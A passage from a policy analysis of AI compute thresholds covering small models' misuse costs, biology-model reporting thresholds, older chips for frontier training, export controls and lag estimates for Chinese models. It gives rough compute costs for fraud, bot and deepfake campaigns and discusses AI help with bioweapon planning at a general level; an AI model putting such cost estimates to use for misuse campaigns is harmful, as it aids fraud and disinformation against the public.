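*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the policy research organisation RAND, argues that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are already dangerous and that rules based on computing power miss them. Its evidence is mainly a survey of how fast models are shrinking and a simulation of what harmful campaigns would cost to run.

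For the survey, Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. At each date he took all the models above a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. This was a modest standard, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 per cent. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Training compute may also not have fallen as much as size, because developers can improve a small model by training it on more text. The result mainly shows that people can run a model of a given ability on cheaper machines.

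For the simulation, he modelled four campaigns on real cases:

- 2,500 to 25,000 fraudulent emails to a company's staff over two to four weeks, after a 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million
- 50,000 to 100,000 social media posts over a similar period, after a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum
- around 100,000 fake nude images over two to three months, after DeepNude, a 2019 program whose output criminals have used for blackmail
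- a phone call in a cloned voice, with each reply ready within one or two seconds

Puri measured the computing needed for each step, such as one image or one post, on a V100, a 2017 chip that falls below the US export thresholds. He added up the steps repeatedly, varying the size of the model and the length of the messages. To allow for anything he had missed, he raised the upper estimates tenfold and cut the lower ones tenfold. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle a large part of the resulting range. Ten V100s would provide more computing than even the highest estimate requires. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand and have an aggregate TPP of 20,000, one six-hundredth of the US threshold of November 2026.

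A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A hundred thousand posts of 100 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a 30-billion-parameter model would need 6 × 10^17 FLOP to generate them. A V100 would take 80 minutes at peak speed, and would finish well within two weeks even at a small fraction of that speed.

Puri's main caveat is that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out every campaign. The evidence is strongest for images and audio. In studies he cites, people could tell whether a face or a voice was fake only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The image model had under a billion parameters, and some of the audio models had under 10 million. In another study, on political persuasion, models with as few as 7 billion parameters persuaded people about as well as many larger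 ones. For fraudulent emails, however, he relies on a test of Claude 3.5, a large closed model, and notes that some small open models have since overtaken it in a public ranking. A good ranking doesn't prove that a small model can keep deceiving a suspicious accountant over ten emails. Puri expects small models to reach the necessary level soon if they haven't already, which is reasonable given how quickly they have improved.

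Computing power also seldom limits fraudsters. In the email simulation, the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, and a bot campaign needs thousands of accounts that the platform has not closed. Banks, platforms and the police can act on those parts of the crime regardless of which model wrote the messages.

Defenders of compute rules can reply that limits on computing at least keep harmful campaigns from growing. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more computing means more harm, but not for disinformation, because the Brexit network was small and is thought to have influenced a major political event. The simulation shows that someone could cheaply repeat the campaign, but it doesn't show that doing so would change a vote, because the number of posts is a weak measure of influence.

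### Why a lower line would hit ordinary users

One response is to lower the threshold enough to cover these campaigns. To test this, Puri estimated how much computing five legitimate jobs need. The table compares them with the two text campaigns. The campaign totals are based on his ranges for model size, message length and number of messages, assume two FLOP per parameter for each token, and exclude his tenfold allowances.

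| Job | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Bot posts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects for four hours in a driverless car | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
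| Training a recommendation model once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri reports that every legitimate job took more computing than any of the campaigns. His published figures don't support this for the call centre or the email screening. He also gives the email total as 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million. With the correct total, the screening and the smallest bot campaign each take about 10^16 FLOP.

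His conclusion about policy still holds, because it only requires that the two groups overlap. A limit on computing use low enough to stop the smallest bot campaign would also stop the protein predictions and the recommendation model. An H100 at peak speed performs 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, so enforcing such a limit would mean metering nearly every computer in use. No threshold on training compute that regulators have considered would help, because the campaigns only run models that someone else has already trained.

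These harms show that premise 3 of the challenge is true in a limited sense, because small models can do dangerous things that the rules don't cover. But they are a poor argument against the current thresholds, which lawmakers set to identify the most capable general models. California and New York count a harm as catastrophic only if it involves a frontier model. DeepNude didn't match frontier models at any task, and it appeared four years before any government proposed a compute threshold.

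### Biology models and the 10^23 line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a separate, lower reporting threshold for biological models. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers of models above either threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

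Biological sequence models learn from DNA or proteins much as language models learn from text. They can predict whether a mutation is harmful or propose new proteins for medicine. Examples include Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
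| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 2,048 H100s |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | H100s |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 768 A100s |

The compute figures are estimates by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. NVIDIA gives the number of chips used for Evo 2, and its *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* names the type of chip used for ESM3. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the third model, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, exceeded the order's threshold sixfold.

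Evo 2, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B all took too much compute to train to count as small specialised models. Eight H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need more than 22 years to train Evo 2 and almost 11 to train ESM3. Yet all three models fall far below the thresholds for general models. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a customer with all the chips allowed under the US threshold of November 2026 could repeat its training in about 87 days. The 768 A100s used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B have a third of the TPP that the US threshold allows.

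President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to notes to the U.S. Code. A later order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The AI Act and the two state laws set no separate threshold for biology.

### What the biological line would have caught

Training compute is a partial guide to what a biology model can do. According to its developers, larger versions of Biohub's ESM3, which ranged from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters, solved harder protein-design problems. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have identified the few largest biology models, much as 10^26 does for language models.

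The threshold would have missed most other biological models. Brixi and colleagues also released a smaller version of Evo 2, with 6.5 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is just under the threshold and which eight H100s could perform in 11 months. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, and most of the biology models among them have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Tools for a single biological task tend to be smaller still. According to Epoch AI, the top specialised models use about a tenth as much training compute as the top protein language models.

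The order's lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left another gap. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. In its analysis of the order, Epoch AI calculated that such a model could train on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still have mostly other data in its training set. Neither threshold would have covered it, although it might match or outperform smaller models trained only on biology.

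The choice of training data affects how dangerous a model is at least as much as the amount of computing does. Brixi and colleagues left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of Evo 2's training data. When they tested the model on proteins from human viruses, its output was close to random. Yet Evo 2 used more computing than any other biology model in their comparison, so ranking the models by compute would have made it look the most worrying. Brixi and colleagues warn that later training for a specific task could undo the protection. Because the weights are public, nobody can prevent that training.

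Epoch AI also considers data, rather than computing, the main limit on what biology models can do across the field, and suspects that computing matters even less for misuse. Developers have documented safeguards for only 1.4 per cent of the biology models that are not language models, compared with 95 per cent of the frontier language models. The universities that build most biology tools have therefore taken far fewer precautions than the companies that train the largest general models.

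RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools by what they can do. They placed 13 in the category of highest concern and another 15 in a group that needs case-by-case review, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Experts have to examine each tool to rate it this way, and the field is growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

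### What else a biological attack would require

A design on a computer cannot harm anyone until someone makes it and finds that it works. ESM3's best-known success, a new fluorescent protein, shows how much testing even a harmless design can take. The developers made 96 candidates in the laboratory, and the most interesting one was fifty times dimmer than similar natural proteins. They had to make another 96 to find one of normal brightness. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that AI design does not replace experiments, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that someone must physically produce and evaluate any DNA that a model proposes.

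The National Academies committee considered three dangers: new toxins and other molecules, more harmful versions of existing pathogens, and entirely new viruses. In 2025, tools could not design a new virus that could cause an epidemic, largely because they had too little data on what makes viruses spread and cause disease. Designers have made some progress since. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes a designed 11-gene genome for a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. This is a long way from a human pathogen, but the institute calls it a proof of concept for larger designs.

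The user of a biology model must also know what to ask and how to judge the answer. General models may increasingly provide that knowledge. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports that general-purpose agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes that general models do well on biological research tasks once they have suitable tools. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon with a frontier model's help.

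Those trials measured plans, and carrying out a plan is much harder. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, finds an important gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and real laboratory capability, although studies of people working with AI suggest that AI could help somewhat. But some of the added risk doesn't depend on helping novices. The Commission reports that protein-design tools have made it harder for companies that sell DNA to recognise dangerous orders. This weakens an existing defence even if the buyer has no frontier model, and a skilled team would benefit most.

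How much a small biology model adds to the danger therefore depends on who has it. It seems to add little for someone without training unless a capable general model or an expert guides its use, so rules on frontier models still cover an important part of the risk. For a group with scientists and a laboratory, it might add something by itself, and no general compute threshold would apply to it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that open tools and data, including those from universities, cause more concern than drug companies' private ones. Hacking is similar in that small models can spot some flaws in code that software selects for them, as AISLE's tests showed, but exploiting flaws across a whole network takes much broader ability.

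### Dangers that need breadth and long independent work

Other dangers come from AI systems that can do a wide range of work for a long time without help. One is automated AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable systems. Another is a model that can copy and spread itself, which is on the list of tests in the 2023 order. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence mainly addresses dangers like these.

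A researcher has to choose a question, know what others have tried, design an experiment, write and debug the code, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to do next. The method behind VibeThinker-3B and Little Dragon works for only some of these tasks, because it depends on automatic checking. A program can time a kernel or run a test, but it can't determine whether a research question was worth asking, and even people might need months to find out.

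Small models also store too few facts, as the tests of factual recall showed. A search tool helps when it is clear what to look for, but in research the useful fact is often one that nobody thought to search for, such as an old result from a neighbouring field.

Long tasks are harder still, because mistakes accumulate. Even Kimi K3, which has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B, seldom finished the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated intrusion. This evidence is indirect, because the institute didn't test any small models on that intrusion and the task was hacking rather than research. Still, a model made for contest problems is unlikely to do better at an open-ended project lasting weeks.

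A developer could try to get around this by combining many small specialists, one for each part of the work. This can work when the job splits into similar pieces, as when Fort's scanner went through an operating system file by file, but research rarely divides so neatly. A coordinator has to choose which specialist to use, judge the results and change the plan when an experiment fails, which takes most of the breadth that the specialists lack. Small models can still speed up human researchers or a larger model. Little Dragon already does this in a small way, since faster kernels reduce the chip time that every experiment needs.

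The barrier is likely to fall over time. Open models that fit on a gaming card are already not far behind the frontier on benchmarks, so a general model small enough for a home computer may eventually do research that only the largest models can do now. Its owner would still need chips for the experiments. Some ideas can be tested with very little computing. One study compared old and new training data at 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under an hour. But improvements that show their full value only in large training runs would remain out of reach for anyone without a large cluster.

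## What older chips can and cannot do for a developer at the frontier

A developer that can't get the newest chips can link a larger number of older ones into a cluster. This takes more money, electricity and engineering, but it works for a single training run. However, a frontier developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. The two models people usually cite as proof that older chips are enough, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, hardly test that claim, because their developers seem to have used chips from what was then the newest generation.

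### One training run on three generations

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If its chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, it needs

chips = 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × peak FLOP per second)

The table uses 16-bit speeds. The power and rent come from figures for eight-chip servers in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The paper's Hopper figures are for the H200, so the H100's true rent is probably a little lower.

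| Chip | Chips needed | Maximum power (megawatts) | Electricity (gigawatt-hours) | Rent for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 92,800 | 75 | 181 | $306 million |
| H100 | 29,300 | 37 | 90 | $198 million |
| B200 | 12,900 | 23 | 55 | $137 million |

Replacing one B200 takes seven A100s, but the A100 cluster costs only 2.2 times as much, because an A100 rents for less than a third of the price of a B200. The H100 cluster costs 45 per cent more than the B200 cluster. A well-funded company could pay either premium. It could also keep to 12,900 chips, but on A100s the run would take two years, and the model would be outdated by the time it was finished.

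Even the V100, which anyone can export without a licence, could in theory do the run, but it would take about 231,000 of them, drawing 101 megawatts. A developer is unlikely to find that many working V100s, since the chip dates from 2017.

### Memory, links and number formats

With 80 gigabytes on every chip, the A100 cluster has more than three times the total memory of the H100 cluster and nearly twice the total memory bandwidth of either of the other clusters. Its weakness is communication between chips. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine the adjustments each has calculated for the model, and only the eight chips inside a server share the fastest links. Data sent between servers crosses a slower network, which has to connect 11,600 servers in the A100 cluster and 1,600 in the B200 cluster.

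A larger cluster also breaks down more often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, the A100 cluster would have about 51 failures a day and the B200 cluster seven. A failure can halt the whole run until the developer restarts it from a saved copy. The assumption of 40 per cent therefore favours the A100s over the B200s. At 30 per cent, the developer would need nearly 124,000 A100s.

Number formats widen the gap further. Hopper and Blackwell chips can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers at twice their 16-bit speed, but the A100 can't train in this format. A developer would need 14,600 H100s or 6,400 B200s to train entirely in 8 bits, but 92,800 A100s to do the same training in 16 bits, so one B200 would be worth about 14 A100s. Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, but as of December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no company that had used them to speed up the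 training of a large model.

### Older chips have already trained frontier models

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which had counted over 30 such models by 2025. OpenAI has never said which chips it used, but it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before NVIDIA was shipping H100s in quantity, and outside analysts estimate that it used about 25,000 A100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, 25,000 A100s would take 78 days to perform the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP usually estimated for GPT-4's training.

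xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, estimates the total at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold in the two state laws.

A limit on chip generation makes a given amount of training compute slower and more expensive to obtain, but it doesn't cap the total. How much slower depends on how many older chips the developer can still get. US export controls also restrict the A100 and H100, so a Chinese developer can't make up for the missing B200s by legally importing those older chips in bulk.

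Developers eventually stop using older chips for frontier work. The Institute for Progress found that they had kept using each recent generation to train frontier models for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. NVIDIA now releases a new generation roughly every year, so developers will probably use future chips at the frontier for less time.

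### The argument over selling Hoppers to China

Critics of chip controls use this arithmetic to argue that limiting the newest chips achieves little. The Institute for Progress used it to argue that the United States should withhold older chips too, in an analysis published in December 2025, just before news that the Commerce Department would allow H200 sales to China.

It estimated that a Chinese laboratory with H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one at about 50 per cent higher cost, and expected the Chinese government to pay part of the difference. The estimate compares the H200 with the B300, a later and faster Blackwell chip than the B200, with both running at 8 bits. The H200 delivers about 70 per cent as much training speed per dollar as the B300.

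For running models, NVIDIA advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200. The Institute for Progress broke that number down:

- A factor of 2 came from running the Blackwell system in 4 bits.
- A factor of 3.5 came from linking the H200s poorly, when NVIDIA had once advertised much larger linked groups of Hopper chips.
- A factor of 2.5 disappears once the comparison is per dollar, because H200s are cheaper.

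Together these adjustments account for a factor of about 18 out of the 30, leaving an advantage of 1.7 times. The second adjustment is the weakest, since NVIDIA no longer seems to sell the larger groups. Without those groups, Blackwell keeps an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times per dollar when a very large mixture-of-experts model has to answer quickly. Much of what frontier companies sell is quick answers from models of this kind.

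The Institute for Progress then modelled how much new computing each country would gain in 2026. With no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. The range depends on whether American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. With unlimited H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.0 times at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit arithmetic, depending mostly on how much China bought. (The article's own summary puts the lowest figure at 1.2.)

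Neither extreme came about. The analysis assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy H200s and eager to do so, but by December 2026 China had in effect blocked their import to favour domestic chips, Mint reports. Smuggling and renting continued. The same article cites a later estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips for another fifth. The scenarios are still a useful measure of what older chips are worth in bulk. They support the critics' arithmetic on that point, although the analysis reaches the opposite policy conclusion.

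### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-V3 became the standard example of a frontier model built on restricted hardware, but its 2,048 H800 chips still did arithmetic fast and were slow only in the links between them. The training run was also small. Even DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on V3, took less than half the EU's upper threshold in total. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, the same cluster would need almost four years to reach 10^26 operations. V3 is good evidence that skilled engineers can get a strong model out of a modest amount of computing, but it is little help in judging whether many weak chips can replace strong ones, because DeepSeek didn't try that.

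Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s too, according to InfoQ (2025). The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 topped a coding leaderboard and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

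A week earlier, the hardware analysts SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, contrasted that claim with K3. She argued that export controls and the huge American spending on data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability, and that K3 shows a small laboratory with good judgement can reduce the computing power a frontier model needs. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* collects her argument and several replies. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agreed that talent and good research had made up for much of the shortage, but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

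Reports about K3's hardware support Patel's addition. Moonshot trained K3 on NVIDIA chips that included Blackwells, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. Moonshot reportedly used two Chinese companies' data centres. Neither had enough Blackwells, so it had to join eight-chip servers across sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. White House official Michael Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with GB300s, a top Blackwell product, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. These accounts come from unnamed sources and one government with an interest in the matter, but they agree that K3 was not trained on old chips alone.

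K3 also took a lot of computing by Moonshot's standards. If the company trained it on about as many tokens as K2.5, training took roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times K2's total. *Kimi K3* puts the gain from better methods at about 2.5 times. Extra computing would therefore have contributed more to the improvement in pre-training than better methods did.

On that estimate, 2,400 B200s, 5,600 H100s or 17,600 A100s could have finished the run in 100 days, so K3's size did not make Blackwells necessary. Moonshot still went to great trouble to get them and wants more for the larger K4, which suggests it did not have an ample supply of other chips.

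Outsiders can rarely check which chips trained a model. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation of the roughly 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no indication of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of them. Developers may also hide the evidence. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells and would probably remove the technical traces (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Ríos and colleagues cite other reports that DeepSeek V4 used a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips. People who cite a new Chinese model as proof of what old or weak chips can do are therefore usually guessing which chips it was trained on.

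### Chips for experiments

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, estimated its share of research and development computing at three companies:

| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
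| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The companies spent the rest on trial runs, generating training data, and models they never released. At these shares, the $137 million run on B200s would be part of a programme costing $600 million to $1.4 billion. Doing everything on A100s would cost between $1.4 billion and $3.2 billion. The extra cost looks bearable for one run but becomes a serious burden across the whole programme, and the slower experiments also add months of waiting.

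A follower might avoid some of this by copying what the leaders have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, so Denain and Wu leave the question open.

Other evidence suggests that good ideas need surprisingly little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) worked out how much computing went into the original experiments behind 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no FLOP because they only rearranged calculations whose result was already known, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

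Barnett found that limiting everyone to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would limiting total compute to the amount used to train GPT-2. He concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Barnett counted the published experiments behind ideas that succeeded. Companies also pay for ideas that fail, and for checking that promising ones still work at full scale. He lists both as omissions, along with post-training and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret. A researcher with eight H100s might well have invented half of these methods, but would have found it much harder to learn which ones to trust in a run costing $100 million.

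The computing used for a typical improvement also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware required grew about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, slightly more than a listed company can rent in one data centre without a licence under the November 2026 rule. Limits that hardly affected research in the past might therefore begin to constrain it.

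Post-training adds to the demand for chips. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing was about 5 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 per cent by late 2026. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. If half of the 10^26 FLOP in the worked case were reinforcement learning at 10 per cent of the chips' peak performance, the developer would need 2.5 times as many chips of any generation, or 232,000 A100s.

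Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, also reports that the chip shortage leaves researchers in Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for those laboratories to recruit from American ones. She accepts that China's plentiful electricity helps it run less efficient chips. This makes the electricity use in the table's A100 column easier to meet, but it can't make up for a lack of chips.

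### Chips for users

Somaia defended small laboratories but conceded that they may be unable to afford to serve the models they make. This happened to Moonshot, which reportedly relied on the H20, a Hopper chip that NVIDIA weakened for the Chinese market, to run K3. Moonshot recommended at least 64 of these chips for one installation. It soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list.

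K3's size makes older chips awkward for this work. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding it requires 18 A100s, spread over three servers with slower links between them. Even a server with eight B200s is too small. But memory speed matters more for this work than processing power, so Moonshot could still use the H20 to serve a model close to the frontier, even though the chip has only about a sixth of the H200's processing power.

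A developer short of chips can publish its model's weights so that other companies can run the model on their own chips. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks the shortage partly explains why Chinese developers publish so freely. If so, chip controls have had the unwelcome side effect of spreading strong models further, which has helped every small developer that wants a free model to train its own with. Ball's employer competes with these models, so his view isn't neutral, but the waiting list is some evidence for it.

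### How far behind Chinese models are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, publishes the most detailed official estimate. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier when it tested the model in April. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions:

probability that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

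Here θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty. CAISI chose the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then compared V4 with American models and found that GPT-5, released eight months earlier, had about the same ability.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 only two months behind. The two estimates differ mainly because they used different tests. V4 scored 97 per cent to GPT-5.5's 100 on a mathematics contest, but 44 to 78 on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 32 to 71 on hacking problems. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it chose its tests beforehand and DeepSeek couldn't have tuned V4 to the private ones.

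Its claim that the gap is widening is less well supported. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed about the same. The Decoder also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open models' lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. CAISI and the British institute later tested K3's hacking and found it well behind, but did not give the lag in months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks K3 is at least four months behind overall, and warns in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now". When progress speeds up, the same number of months means a larger difference in ability.

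None of these numbers measures what older chips can do. DeepSeek and Moonshot fell four to eight months behind while they apparently had some Blackwells, could rent more, and could learn from American models. A developer confined to A100s would presumably lag further, but this hasn't been tested. The lag also reflects differences in money, staff and data, so chip controls can't account for all of it.

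### Signs of delay since November 2026

Tighter access may provide a better test. The new rule on remote access took effect in November, when American developers were also making their models harder to distil.

Only one report describes a delay that has already happened. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) has pushed back its release calendar because it can get fewer advanced chips, according to a Reuters story relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. His statement about his own company's plans is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, though executives may also find chip rules a convenient excuse for a late product.

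Everything else is a forecast. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and that Alibaba would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips of its own design. Nobody has measured a nine-month gap; the figure in the Tom's Hardware article is an estimate of how far the gap could grow, up from three to six months in September.

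The current rankings don't settle the question either. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro in October, before the rule existed, so the rule can't have held it back.

Large companies have ways to reduce the effect of limited access to chips. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled NVIDIA chips, that middlemen might rent computing in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and that many H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer options, because they make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money.

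These developers may soon be able to turn to a Chinese chip, instead of an old American one, as the alternative to a rented Blackwell. The bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. For now, supply is limited. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable.

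The first large Chinese models trained entirely under the November rule will probably appear in 2027. If they are late or fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much is due to a lack of chips and how much to the crackdown on distillation, unless their developers publish what they trained on.

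## How the rules could be changed, and what each change would catch

Reformers have proposed changes to nearly every part of these rules. Four models make the proposals easier to compare.

VibeThinker-3B solves contest problems and Little Dragon speeds up kernels. Neither is dangerous, so a safety rule should leave both alone. The third model is a hypothetical biology model. A university trains it with 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as the smaller version of Evo 2, but includes in its training data the human viruses that Evo 2's developers left out. Somebody ought to examine it before its release. The fourth is a large general model like Grok 3, trained on H100s with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule should cover it while it is near the frontier, however old its chips are.

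| Change | VibeThinker-3B | Little Dragon | Biology model | Large model on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Should a rule cover it?* | *No* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* |
| Lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No | Already |
| Add a biology threshold of 10^22 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Already |
| Cover students of teachers above 10^25 FLOP | Unknown | Very probably | No | Already |
| Count test-time compute | Only in heavy use | No | No | Already |
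| Test for dangerous capabilities | No | No | If tested | If tested |
| Cover developers that spend over $1 billion a year | No | Yes, through Amazon | No | Yes |
| Check models above 10^25 FLOP before their weights are released | No | No | No | If released |
| Limit research that makes training cheaper | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| Strengthen defences against misuse | No misuse to stop | No misuse to stop | Some misuse | Some misuse |

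"Already" means that the current thresholds in Europe, California and New York cover a model of that size without the change. Only the biology threshold and the capability tests match the first row. The biology threshold matches because it was set low enough to catch this model, and the tests match only if someone runs them.

### A lower threshold

The simplest change is to lower the threshold as training methods improve, which Barnett says the draft treaty would require. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel choose the new figure. The panel would meet regularly and track results on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would adjust the threshold, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

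A moderate cut to the compute threshold would add little regulatory burden and catch little. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 above 10^24. Lowering the EU's threshold to 10^24 would bring in models like DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, but none of the three small models in the table.

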